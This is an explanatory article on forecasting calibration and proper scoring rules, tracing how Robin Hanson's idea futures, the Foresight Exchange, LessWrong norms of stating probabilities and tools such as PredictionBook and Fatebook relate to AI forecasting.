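# How Rationalist Calibration Culture and Online Forecasting Communities Shaped AI Forecasting

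## What calibration is and how forecasts are scored

AI forecasting is the practice of putting probabilities or dates on future developments in artificial intelligence, such as the year a system will match human experts at some task, and later checking them against what happened. Academics, staff at AI companies, paid forecasters and hobbyists all do it. Some came to it through an online scene that formed in the late 2000s around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers and readers regularly stated their beliefs as percentages, scored themselves and bet in public. Did that scene supply the people and habits of AI forecasting, or would the field look much the same without it?

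The rationalist community is the network of readers and writers around LessWrong and related blogs. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and whose donors have funded much forecasting work. This overlap makes influence harder to trace, because two AI forecasters may have read the same blogs and taken money from the same funders without learning anything from each other.

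The concepts that the rationalists took up are older than the blogs, and mostly come from psychology and weather forecasting.

### Calibration and overconfidence

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, the things she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and so on. Psychologists first measured this by asking people quiz questions, such as whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer, and how sure they were of their answers. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, an early report on such experiments, people are usually overconfident on moderately difficult questions, and are typically right only 75% of the time when they put their chance of being right at 90%.

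Weather forecasters were also overconfident at first. In 1950, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, after whom the most common forecasting score is named, published a table of 85 rain forecasts. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained about half the time. Later generations did much better. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* lists National Weather Service forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers as groups with little or no overconfidence, and notes that all of them get regular feedback. Rain forecasters learn the answer the next day, while people forecasting the arrival of human-level AI may wait decades and can practice only on nearer and smaller questions.

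Being calibrated is different from being right. LessWrong's wiki page *Calibration* compares two people who each choose between two options. One claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while the other claims 99% and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated but knows very little, and the second is overconfident but much better informed. The first person lacks discrimination, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

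In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) showed that a person who gets no feedback between answers should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if she regards those events as independent. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten AI milestones that all depend on whether computing power keeps growing. If all ten happen, or none do, her record will look badly calibrated even if 80% was a sensible number. Kadane and Lichtenstein suspected that the overconfidence findings would hold up despite this problem, but they thought that efforts to train people in calibration might be misplaced. The problem is more serious for AI forecasts, which tend to share a few big assumptions, than for trivia questions about canal lengths.

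### The Brier score

Forecasters need a single number that rewards both calibration and discrimination. A score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, with higher being better, doesn't work because it rewards exaggeration. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting site that hosts many AI questions, tests this rule on the roll of a fair die. The true chance of a six is about 17%. A forecaster who honestly says 17% averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80.

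Brier wanted a rule that forecasters could not play in this way. He complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that the scoring systems of his day tempted forecasters to hedge, since it was often easier to analyse the score than the weather. His answer was to square the error. If $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

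$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2,$$

averaged over all questions, with lower being better. Two lines show why exaggeration no longer pays. Let $q$ be the true chance of the event. The expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$. The other term is zero when $p=q$ and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster does best by stating the probability they believe. For the die, an honest forecast of 17% now has an expected score of 0.139, and a forecast of 5% has a worse expected score of 0.153.

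A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. It is strictly proper if honest reporting is the only way to get the best expected score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, who is better known for designing the programming language Lisp and helping to found AI research.

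### A worked example

Take ten yes-or-no questions, of which five turn out yes. Forecaster A says 50% on all ten. Forecaster B says 80% on five of them, of which four come true, and 20% on the other five, of which one comes true. Both are perfectly calibrated. A's error is 0.5 every time, so A scores $0.5^2 = 0.25$. B misses by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, which gives

$$\frac{8 \times 0.04 + 2 \times 0.64}{10} = 0.16.$$

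B wins because B could tell the likely questions from the unlikely ones. The Brier score splits into parts that make this visible. In the version that Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, review and extend,

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} + \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination}.$$

Uncertainty, here 0.25, is the score a forecaster would get by stating the overall rate every time. When forecasts are grouped by stated probability, miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the overall rate. In B's groups, 80% and 20% of the events happened, against 50% overall, so B's discrimination is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. B's miscalibration is 0, so B's score is $0.25 + 0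 - 0.09 = 0.16$.

Forecaster C sorts the questions exactly as B does but is badly overconfident, saying 99% where B says 80% and 1% where B says 20%.

| | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Two-sided Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| B (80% and 20%) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| C (99% and 1%) | 0.036 | 0.09 | 0.196 | 0.39 | 0.93 |

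On the Brier score C still beats A comfortably: knowing something and overstating it is better than knowing nothing.

The two-sided column is there because the two scales are often confused. Some tournaments add the squared error on "yes" to the squared error on "no", which doubles every score for a yes-or-no question. Brier's original formula did this. *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from GJ Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of a research tournament called the Good Judgment Project, gives the same version, with a scale from 0 to 2 and a score of 0.18 for a 70% forecast of something that happens. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on the one-sided scale and 0.50 on the two-sided scale. A score of 0.3 is therefore worse than always forecasting 50% on the one-sided scale but respectable on the two-sided scale, so a Brier score means little unless its scale is given.

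Brier also saw that calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In his main example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 on his two-sided scale, where lower is better, while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. That constant forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated on the ten occasions but would not have helped anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella on a given day.

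### The logarithmic score

The main rival takes the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{log score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome}).$$

When the log score is written with a minus sign, lower is better; Metaculus leaves the sign out, so higher is better there. The log score is also strictly proper, and it differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes. The worst possible Brier score on one question is 1, while a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad log score. According to Metaculus, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if she is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong.

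This is why C ranks last in the final column of the table. B, who is calibrated and discriminating, beats both others on either rule, but the two rules rank A and C in opposite orders. Waghmare and Ziegel show that this can happen generally. Proper rules all rank the true probabilities best, but they can rank imperfect forecasters differently even on unlimited data, and every real forecaster is imperfect.

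The choice between Brier and log scores matters most for probabilities near 0 or 1. If one person gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%, their Brier scores will differ by less than 0.02 whatever happens. If the catastrophe happens, their log scores will be 4.6 and 6.9. The Brier score is therefore almost useless for comparing forecasters who disagree tenfold about rare events.

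### What a score can and cannot compare

Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that forecasters' average scores are directly comparable only if they answered the same questions. A person who forecasts only whether the sun will rise can get a near-perfect Brier score. Statisticians often try to correct for difficulty by comparing a score with that of a reference forecast, such as the historical average. Gneiting and Raftery note that these "skill scores" are generally improper, meaning forecasters can sometimes gain by misreporting their beliefs, although with the Brier score this gain shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

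Splitting a score into calibration and discrimination causes problems when the questions are mixed. Unlike daily rain forecasts, a set of questions about elections, chip exports and benchmark results has no meaningful base rate, because the share that resolve "yes" depends on how each question was phrased. For example, a 70% forecast that a model will come out by June is equivalent to a 30% forecast that it won't. Merkle and Hartman found that calibration and discrimination values change with such labelling, and they propose averaging over many ways of grouping the answers. The results can also shift with how the analyst rounds probabilities into groups. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) presents a method that removes this weakness and works for any proper scoring rule, including the log score. A calibration chart for a few dozen assorted AI questions deserves considerable caution.

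### Tournaments, markets and platforms

In a forecasting tournament, people or teams give probabilities on the same questions, so organisers can compare their scores and rank them. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes such contests as competitions on a level playing field that show who makes more accurate estimates and on which topics. Each question needs resolution criteria, the written conditions for settling it, and these are hard to write well. GJ Open's staff describe a tension between precise questions, which are easy to judge, and questions broad enough to matter. For example, "Will AI match human intelligence by 2040?" is an important question, but it is almost impossible to judge until someone specifies what would count as a match.

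In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar sells for 30 cents, one can read the price as a probability of about 30%. Traders win or lose money (or points) instead of receiving a score. Markets handle distant events poorly. The Alignment Forum wiki page *Scoring Rules* notes that ranking people by profit discourages forecasts on long-term questions. This is a serious limitation for AI forecasting, whose most important questions may take decades to settle.

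A forecasting platform is a website that hosts questions, collects forecasts from anyone who signs up and keeps their records. GJ Open and Metaculus ask for probabilities, and GJ Open groups its questions into themed contests called challenges. Other sites run as markets. The wiki pages on LessWrong describe Kalshi, where traders use real money, and Manifold, which uses play money and lets whoever creates a market decide how it resolves.

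A proper formula does not guarantee a proper contest. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that GJ Open's rule is not proper and that Metaculus tournaments, as they then stood, gave people a reason to distort their probabilities for a better shot at the few places that paid. The logic of the prizes is simple enough. An honest forecaster who agrees with the crowd will finish in the middle and win nothing. By exaggerating she will probably do worse, but she raises her chance of finishing first. (Metaculus has since changed its rules, bringing in a new tournament score in March 2024.)

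A subtler distortion arises when a question can close early only if the answer is yes, such as whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030. Most questions about AI milestones are of this kind. If the site averages a forecaster's daily scores over only the days the question was open, an early forecast counts for far more when the event happens soon than when it never happens. The forecaster therefore gains by starting with too high a probability and lowering it later. Metaculus guards against this by including the days left after an early close in the average, with a score of zero.

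### What would show that a habit came from somewhere

A Brier score in an AI report doesn't show that its author learned to forecast on LessWrong, since Brier worked at the Weather Bureau and psychologists ran the early calibration experiments. The log score is even weaker evidence, because minimising it is equivalent to maximum likelihood, the standard way of fitting statistical models, and machine-learning researchers use it daily for that purpose.

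A person's documented path is better evidence of influence. If someone practised on a platform, built a public record there and then published AI forecasts, the dates and posts can establish the order of events, but not that the person would have done nothing similar otherwise. A borrowed method also counts as evidence if the borrower credits the source or copies a feature that has no other likely origin. So does a borrowed question, if its wording or resolution criteria appear on a community site and later in a survey or report.

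Shared membership alone does not prove influence. Someone already worried about AI might take up both LessWrong and forecasting because of that worry, without either leading to the other. People who already forecast for a living or for fun may also have influenced the blogs by bringing their habits to them.

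## How stating probabilities became a norm, 1990 to 2010

One documented path into the rationalist community begins with Robin Hanson, who started the blog Overcoming Bias in 2006. In 1988 Hanson was an AI researcher in California whose friends hoped to improve public debate with a new system of hypertext publishing. According to *Idea Futures*, a project history in the archive of Ars Electronica's digital arts prize, he came to doubt their plan and began to imagine betting markets on questions in science and technology.

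Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, complained that academia rewards researchers for telling a good story and pleasing their peers, and gives them little for being right. He proposed a market in scientific claims, which he called "idea futures" by analogy with corn futures. Anyone could buy or sell a claim, newspapers would report its price as the current state of expert opinion, and people who were right early would make money. The economist Edward Leamer had published a similar scheme in 1986. Hanson wrote in *Leamer's 1986 Idea Futures Proposal*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that he found it only some years after proposing his own.

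Hanson's main example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists accepted it. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered a token bet at odds of 1 to 4, implying at least a 20% chance that his theory was right. Ridicule alone would not have moved the price, so his opponents would have had to let the 20% stand or bet against it until the price fell closer to "impossible".

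Hanson also wanted academics to back their claims with at least a token bet. If someone disputed the market odds, nobody would think it rude to ask whether he had invested in proportion to his wealth and how loudly he was complaining. The blogs later took up the custom of asking people how sure they are and whether they would bet on it. This custom is easier to start than a market because it needs only a group who won't take offence, rather than a bank, traders and a lawful place to operate.

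Hanson's evidence that betting can vindicate an outsider was weaker. For six months, Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist with an unusual theory of weather cycles, had placed about 25 bets a month with the bookmaker William Hill and won 80% of them. Hanson put the chance of doing this by luck between 1 in 200 and 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on how independent the bets were. One odd season can settle dozens of weather bets the same way, which is the problem Kadane and Lichtenstein had raised about calibration.

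### How a claim was written, traded and judged

Traders used pairs of coupons. Suppose a bank sells, for $10, one coupon worth $10 if it rains on Monday and another worth $10 if it does not. The bank takes no risk, because exactly one of them will pay. The buyer keeps the coupon she thinks will pay and sells the other. The rain coupon's market price then serves as the forecast.

In *Gambling for the Good, Trading for the Future* (2002), the legal scholar Tom Bell imagines an amateur who bets on her theory that heat waves are linked to earthquakes. The price opens at 25 cents on the dollar, then drops to 4 cents when geophysicists bet against her. Speculators read a paper on her website and push the price up to 12 cents, and a supportive study from Taiwan raises it to 19. The price moves with each change of opinion, long before the science is settled.

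In Hanson's design, a claim's author writes a set of mutually exclusive answers and finds a judging organisation that agrees to choose among them by a certain date. Judges may give a partial verdict. If they rule 98% in favour, the coupon pays 98% of its face value. Their fee comes out of the coupons, so traders have a reason to sell their coupons before the deadline once opinion has converged.

A small market can't afford a judge. If it holds $10 and the rules cap the fee at 10%, there is only $1 for a judge who wants $5. Hanson proposed gambling the whole $10 on, say, a one-in-five chance of $50. If the gamble fails, every coupon is worthless and nobody needs a verdict. If it succeeds, the coupons are worth five times as much and 10% of the pot pays the judge. Leaving the fee aside, the gamble doesn't change a trader's expected return.

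Hanson expected readers to object that bets suit only clear-cut events like horse races. He replied that any system of rewards needs someone to judge quality, and that subjects too murky for a bet are hard for peer reviewers too. He is right about reviewers, but they can credit a promising idea before it is settled, while a bettor has to wait for the outcome or sell the bet.

### The Foresight Exchange

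A group of friends in Calgary built the first working version, with play money. In 1994 David McFadzean showed them Hanson's article *Idea Futures* from *Extropy*, a magazine that covered subjects including cryonics, space habitation and AI. They met weekly at a university bar to discuss topics such as neural networks and artificial life, and several of them read the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people with the same interests. Two of them, Sean Morgan and Mark James, had a test version running by mid-August and announced it on the list on 23 September. It had about 30 users within a month and more than 600 by April 1995. The Times of India (1998) reported that the Alberta Research Council had agreed to fund the project in 1993, but according to the developers, Morgan and James only worked there and built the game unofficially. The newspaper also reported that Idea Futures was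 renamed the Foresight Exchange in autumn 1996.

Arar (1995), in *On-line users bullish about futures market of punditry*, described the game for readers of the Los Angeles *Daily News* when it had about 1,200 players and 150 claims. Each player received $50 of play money a week, and posting a claim cost $50, to keep people from swamping the site. Members of the mailing lists revised a claim's wording before it opened, and each claim then had a page with its full text and a deadline for judgment. The claim that the Roman Catholic Church would let priests marry by 2005 had a highest bid of 18 cents, a lowest offer of 23 and a last sale at 20. Some claims paid on a sliding scale, such as a coupon on *Waterworld* that paid 2 cents for every million dollars the film earned in its opening weekend, up to a dollar. A player's score was their net worth divided by all the play money they had received,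 so anything above 1 meant a profit, and Hanson's score hovered just above 1.

On his web page *Idea Futures*, Hanson says the exchange was the first general betting game on the web and the first to let users add their own claims. By 2002 a player could buy a claim on cold fusion at 12 and one on a female US president before 2014 at 41. A few claims were about AI.

The prices were better than one might expect from play money. In a letter to *Science*, Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) plotted average prices on the exchange against how often the events happened, and the two matched well. The plot is evidence that the prices were calibrated, but a calibrated market may still not distinguish well between events that will happen and events that won't. Their longer paper, *Extracting collective probabilistic forecasts from Web games* (2001), reported that forecasts from web games were in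 some cases more reliable than expert opinion. Hanson thought the odds were often too optimistic, though not terribly far off.

Markets that used real money faced legal and political obstacles. Under US common law, a transaction is gambling if it involves a prize, a payment to take part and an outcome that depends more on chance than on skill, and Bell was unsure whether a science market would count as gambling. The main American exception, the Iowa Electronic Markets on elections, operated under a letter in which the federal futures regulator promised not to act, and it capped accounts at $500. In 2003 the Pentagon dropped a plan Hanson had helped design for markets on instability in the Middle East, after senators denounced it as betting on terrorism. r6.ca's *Foresight Exchange* (2003), a blog post from that week, credits the controversy with making the play-money game popular.

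Hanson's proposal eventually reached science, with little involvement from LessWrong. *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes how his paper led economists in Stockholm to open a market for betting on which psychology studies would fail to replicate.

### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Overcoming Bias opened in November 2006 as a group blog sponsored by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks to humanity. Its two main writers were Hanson, by then an economics professor, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with advanced AI. Yudkowsky, the blog's most prolific author, had posted on the Extropians list in the 1990s and came from the same scene as the first players of Hanson's game. People in that scene were interested in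 AI well before the blog opened.

Yudkowsky wrote almost daily for Overcoming Bias for long stretches of 2007 and 2008. In February 2009 he and his collaborators launched LessWrong, a site where members could publish posts and vote on one another's writing, and moved his essays there. Overcoming Bias continued as Hanson's blog.

Hanson wanted an institution that would produce a single honest estimate from people who disagreed. Yudkowsky wanted readers to hold their own beliefs as probabilities, whether or not anyone else was trading on them. Readers could start doing this alone and right away.

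### The arguments for explicit numbers

Yudkowsky argued in *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, from July 2007, that a belief about the world should tell its holder what to expect. For example, someone who knows the height of a building and the strength of gravity can predict where a clock's second hand will be when a bowling ball dropped from the top hits the ground. A belief should also rule things out. His example of a belief that fails this test was *élan vital*, the "life force" once used to explain living things. It was compatible with anything an organism might do, so believing in it didn't change what anyone expected to see.

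Beliefs need stated probabilities because most of them make some outcomes unlikely without ruling them out. Yudkowsky had worked this out in *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (2005), using the logarithmic score. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so a theory that accommodates every result can't give much probability to any one of them. Suppose an experiment can produce any whole number from 0 to 99. A vague theory gives each number 1%. A sharp theory gives 90% to the number 51 and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the others. If 51 comes up, the vague theory's log score is 4.6 and the sharp theory's is 0.1, where lower is better. If any other number comes up, the sharp theory scores 6.9, which is worse than the vague theory's 4.6. Without stated probabilities, a defender of the vague theory could say she had expected 51.

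In *Infinite Certainty* (January 2008), Yudkowsky pointed out that a person who claims 99.99% confidence implies she could make 10,000 equally secure statements and be wrong about once. In *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, published the same month, he restated confidence as odds. Going from 99% to 99.9% moves the odds from 99:1 to 999:1, which takes evidence about ten times as strong, and each further nine takes another factor of ten. No finite amount of evidence gets to 100%. The first argument is better as a warning than as a test, since nobody will make and check 10,000 comparable statements. It does work as a test at 90% or 95%, where a few dozen predictions can reveal overconfidence. PredictionBook, a site for recording personal predictions, and similar tools later served roughly that range.

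### What the blogs inherited

Intelligence analysts had known for decades that people could read the same words for probability differently. In 1951 the CIA's estimating office wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official had taken the phrase to mean a chance well below 50%. Kent had meant about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent then proposed fixed meanings, such as 75% for "probable", give or take about 12 points.

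Kent's story now appears regularly in writing about forecasting, but his influence on the early blogs is hard to trace, and many readers probably first read it in Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015). Psychology's influence is much easier to document, because Yudkowsky cited his sources. His chapter on cognitive biases in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) cited an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true answer. About 43% of the true answers fell outside those ranges. Yudkowsky also credited the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability theory as an extension of logic, for much of his view of what a probability is.

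Meanwhile, the psychologist Tetlock had tested pundits' predictions, as Hanson wanted to do with professors'. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war between countries. Tetlock and colleagues report that the experts were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. Those who most disliked leaving questions open were especially likely to exaggerate how far they beat chance on long-range forecasts in their own fields. This is a reason for caution about relying on AI specialists to say when human-level AI will arrive.

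Tetlock could show this only because his experts had given probabilities. When he went back to those who had been wrong, many said they had been nearly right, or right about everything except the timing. Such excuses can't be refuted when the forecast was that something "could well happen", but they don't change the score of a recorded 85%. His book appeared the year before Overcoming Bias opened, so the practice of scoring experts' stated probabilities on world events did not come from the blogs.

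### The objection of false precision

Forecasters usually can't tell a 37% chance from a 36% chance, so a forecaster who says 37% seems to claim too much precision. Kent met this objection inside the CIA from colleagues he nicknamed "poets", who thought that stating odds implied an exactness no analyst had. His "give or take" was a partial concession to them.

When the web game won the Ars Electronica prize in 1995, the artists Henry See and Michael Century objected that it accepted only multiple-choice answers and reduced everything to dollars, according to Hanson's *Reply to Henry See's and Michael Century's Criticisms of Idea Futures*. They had a point, because a price of 12 for cold fusion doesn't include the reasons behind it, which players had to find on the mailing lists.

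Yudkowsky himself objected to false precision in *When (Not) To Use Probabilities* (2008). He described a talk about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. The speaker gave at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers showing the machine to be safe contained a mistake, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that, if they did, it would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives one in a million, which looks like the result of a calculation. Yudkowsky did not object to making the argument in words, but he thought the figures had no basis. He thought putting a number on a gut feeling could help a person notice inconsistencies, such as rating two events together as likelier than one of them alone. But he warned that things a person rates at 1 in 1,000 will not happen one time in a thousand, and that she may do better to act on the feeling directly.

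The best-known reply came a little later, in May 2013, from the psychiatrist who blogs as Scott Alexander and had written for LessWrong since its first year. In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* he took a standard puzzle about breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women tested have cancer, the test catches 80% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is

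$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.8}{0.01 \times 0.8 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 7.8\%.$$

Most doctors guess about 80%. Suppose a doctor forgets the 1% and makes up a figure. If she guesses 3%, the formula gives about 20%. Even if she guesses 10%, which is ten times too high, it gives 48%, still closer to the truth than the intuitive guess of 80%.

It does so because the other two numbers are good. The doctor knows how accurate the test is and how to combine the figures, so little of her answer depends on her guess. The speaker on the collider had only two guesses. Most long-range forecasts lie somewhere between these cases, and it is useful to ask how much of each answer comes from the invented part.

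Defenders of numbers also reply that a stated probability only reports how strongly someone believes something. On this view, saying 37% claims no more accuracy than saying "fairly unlikely", which also stands for a degree of belief but doesn't specify it. This answers the charge of false precision, but the number still doesn't show readers how much evidence is behind it. A 50% forecast for a fair coin and a 50% forecast for a war that the forecaster has barely studied look identical and get the same Brier score, even though a morning's reading might move the second to 20%.

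Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested whether fine distinctions in probability carry any information in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018). They rounded hundreds of thousands of geopolitical forecasts, from the tournament that Tetlock's team later ran, into a few broad bands like those Kent's phrases stand for. This made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss did not depend on a few extreme forecasts. So people can be more precise than the poets allowed, at least on questions that mostly settled within about a year. No comparable set of settled questions exists for testing a figure such as the chance that AI causes human extinction.

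## Tools and yearly habits for practising calibration, from 2008

In 2008, Tricycle Developments, or Trike, the web firm that hosted LessWrong, first released PredictionBook, a free site where people could write down their probabilities and check them. Yudkowsky (2009) recommended it to LessWrong readers in *Track your calibration* as a way to check their own calibration.

### PredictionBook

A PredictionBook user types a statement, a probability and a date by which the answer should be known. Other users can add their own probabilities. After the date, anyone may mark the statement right or wrong, including people who never forecast on it. The site doesn't ask for resolution criteria, so an entry takes seconds to write, but whoever judges it may have to guess what its author meant.

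Each user gets a graph of how often their predictions came true at each level of confidence. The graph starts at 50%, because the site turns a 10% forecast that something will happen into a 90% forecast that it won't. This conversion doesn't change the Brier score, but it can hide a bias. Suppose a user gives 70% to 20 events, of which 11 happen, and 30% to another 20, of which 3 happen. She has overestimated the chances in both groups. The site pools them as 40 predictions made with 70% confidence, of which 11 + 17 = 28 were right, or exactly 70%, so her graph shows perfect calibration.

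Yudkowsky expected users to have difficulty thinking of good short-term predictions and continuing when the results were discouraging, as he thought they probably would be. He hoped that rationalists would challenge one another to put disagreements on record. His example was a disagreement with Michael Vassar, then president of the Singularity Institute, over how many people would attend its 2009 conference. Vassar had been accurate and Yudkowsky too pessimistic.

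Few people took up the habit. In *[LINK] Get paid to train your rationality*, a 2011 LessWrong thread about a new forecasting study, members discussed why PredictionBook had stopped improving. Its most active user was Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who had registered hundreds of predictions, corrected due dates and hid long-overdue entries that nobody had judged. When he asked Trike for new features, the firm showed him its traffic figures. LessWrong had received about 140,000 unique visitors in the previous 30 days, while only four people, including him, had visited PredictionBook more than ten times. Trike's programmers could instead work on LessWrong or on Khan Academy, the free teaching site, whose videos had 25.2 million views. Gwern conceded that, given those figures, PredictionBook was a bad investment.

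Other members of the thread gave more ordinary reasons for staying away. One found it a chore to invent predictions and was not interested in those about other users' private lives. This member wanted to filter entries by topic, and Gwern suggested adding topic words in the comments and searching for them with Google. The member gave up after labelling about 30 predictions, because a search for "personal" also returned predictions about personal computers.

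These figures limit how much we can attribute to PredictionBook. Thousands of people read that they should score their predictions, but in that month at most a handful regularly did so on the community's own site. Some may have used spreadsheets or notebooks, which leave no public trace.

### Games, yearly lists and later trainers

A trivia game avoids both of Yudkowsky's difficulties, since it supplies the questions and gives the answers at once. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that grew out of the LessWrong community and runs workshops on reasoning, offered one called the credence game. The player sees a question with two possible answers, picks one and chooses a confidence between 50% and 99%. The points follow the logarithmic score, scaled so that a 50% guess earns nothing and certainty would earn 100:

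$$\text{points} = 100 \times (1 + \log_2 p),$$

where $p$ is the probability the player gave to the correct answer. A right answer at 90% earns 85 points and a wrong one costs 232. At 99%, a right answer earns 99 points and a wrong one costs 564. A player who is right nine times out of ten will therefore make about 530 points on ten questions by choosing 90%, and only about 325 by choosing 99%. Overconfidence shows up within a few minutes as a falling score.

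Scott Alexander practised publicly on real events. Each year he made numerous predictions, gave each one a probability and scored them when the year ended, according to Econlib (2017), an economics site. By 2017 he had published results for 2014, 2015 and 2016, with a graph of stated probabilities against outcomes. Readers could see his misses as well as his hits, which is rare among people who write about the future. One commenter on Econlib suspected that he was just learning to make fewer predictions.

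One yearly list has too few predictions to measure calibration well. If a blogger makes 15 predictions at 80%, she should expect 12 to come true, but a perfectly calibrated person could easily get anywhere from 10 to 14. Someone whose 80% predictions come true 70% of the time would usually land in the same range. Combining several years' lists gives more information, provided that a single surprise doesn't make many predictions wrong at once. Bloggers also choose their own questions, so their scores can't be compared with one another's.

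The practice later spread to Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI work with close ties to effective altruism. The organisation relied on probabilities in deciding what to fund, and had put a 10% chance on a certain kind of advanced AI arriving within 20 years. In 2016 it hired a developer to build a calibration trainer for its staff and the public. *New web app for calibration training* (Muehlhauser, 2018) announced the result, *Calibrate Your Judgment*. Users sign in, answer questions, state their confidence in each answer and can track their results over time. Muehlhauser expected many people to find it the most useful free trainer available, though he thought a bigger investment could produce a more engaging one. Open Philanthropy has not actively maintained the app since June 2024.

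Quantified Intuitions, which followed in 2022, also began with trivia. Its makers sorted the questions into decks by subject, including one on how the world has changed over 200 years. In 2023 they also released Fatebook, a tool for recording real forecasts that takes much less effort to use than PredictionBook. According to *Fatebook*, the post announcing it, the tool fills in the deadline when a user types a question containing a recognisable date. A browser extension can place a live question inside a web page or shared document, so colleagues can forecast in the report they are already reading. Users can hide one another's forecasts until they have made their own, so that the first forecast doesn't anchor the others.

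Some AI safety researchers adopted Fatebook for their own experiments. A team in MATS, a training programme for the field, had used PredictionBook to forecast the results of its work on the internals of neural networks. The team's leader found the site clunky and blamed it for the delay in writing up how accurate the forecasts had been, so he moved the next group to Fatebook inside its chat channel. This brought a habit from the blogs directly into AI research, though on a small scale and for questions that would be settled within months.

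People who want to practise now have plenty of tools. *Predicting quick start*, a LessWrong guide, calls them scattered and sorts them by type of question. It advises reaching a nearly perfect calibration graph on such exercises before moving on to forecasting.

### What the reader surveys found

Alexander ran LessWrong's reader surveys, which tested whether the community had become calibrated. The 2011 survey, which 1,090 people took, asked for the year Isaac Newton published his *Principia Mathematica* and how confident respondents were that their answer was close enough. Their average confidence was 34%, but 42% were right, so readers were underconfident on this question. Those who put their chance above 50% were very well calibrated, except that 29% of the people who claimed to be 100% sure were wrong.

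The next year's survey, in 2012, had 1,195 responses and asked for the year of Thomas Bayes's birth (1701), allowing an error of 20 years. Average confidence was again about 34%, but a reader who cleaned the data and recounted 998 answers found that only 168, or 17%, were right. Of the 110 people who were roughly 50% sure, 19 were right, and of the 30 who were roughly 80% sure, 11 were. Alexander looked separately at about 210 people who had been members for at least two years and had earned some standing in votes, and they did no better. He wondered what the site was for if its readers had not learned to avoid overconfidence, the bias that is easiest to measure and correct through training, and suggested remedial practice on PredictionBook.

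Several commenters on *2012 survey results* thought this was too harsh. A thousand people had answered, but they had all answered the same question. Almost everyone will seem overconfident if a question is harder than it looks, and underconfident if it is easier. Bayes's birth year is harder than it looks. His famous essay came out after his death, when he would have been 62, so anyone who knew its date and pictured an author in his thirties would place his birth about three decades too late. The average guess was 1767. Someone who got this question wrong at 80% confidence could still be right about 80% of the time over a year of varied questions.

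The same complaint applies to much of the psychology behind calibration training. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst questions how psychologists concluded from two-choice quizzes that people are irrationally confident. People who reason sensibly will sometimes have misleading evidence, and a quiz heavy in misleading questions will make them look biased. Dorst thinks psychologists have been too sure that people are overconfident, and suggests looking for the subjects on which people tend to be misled.

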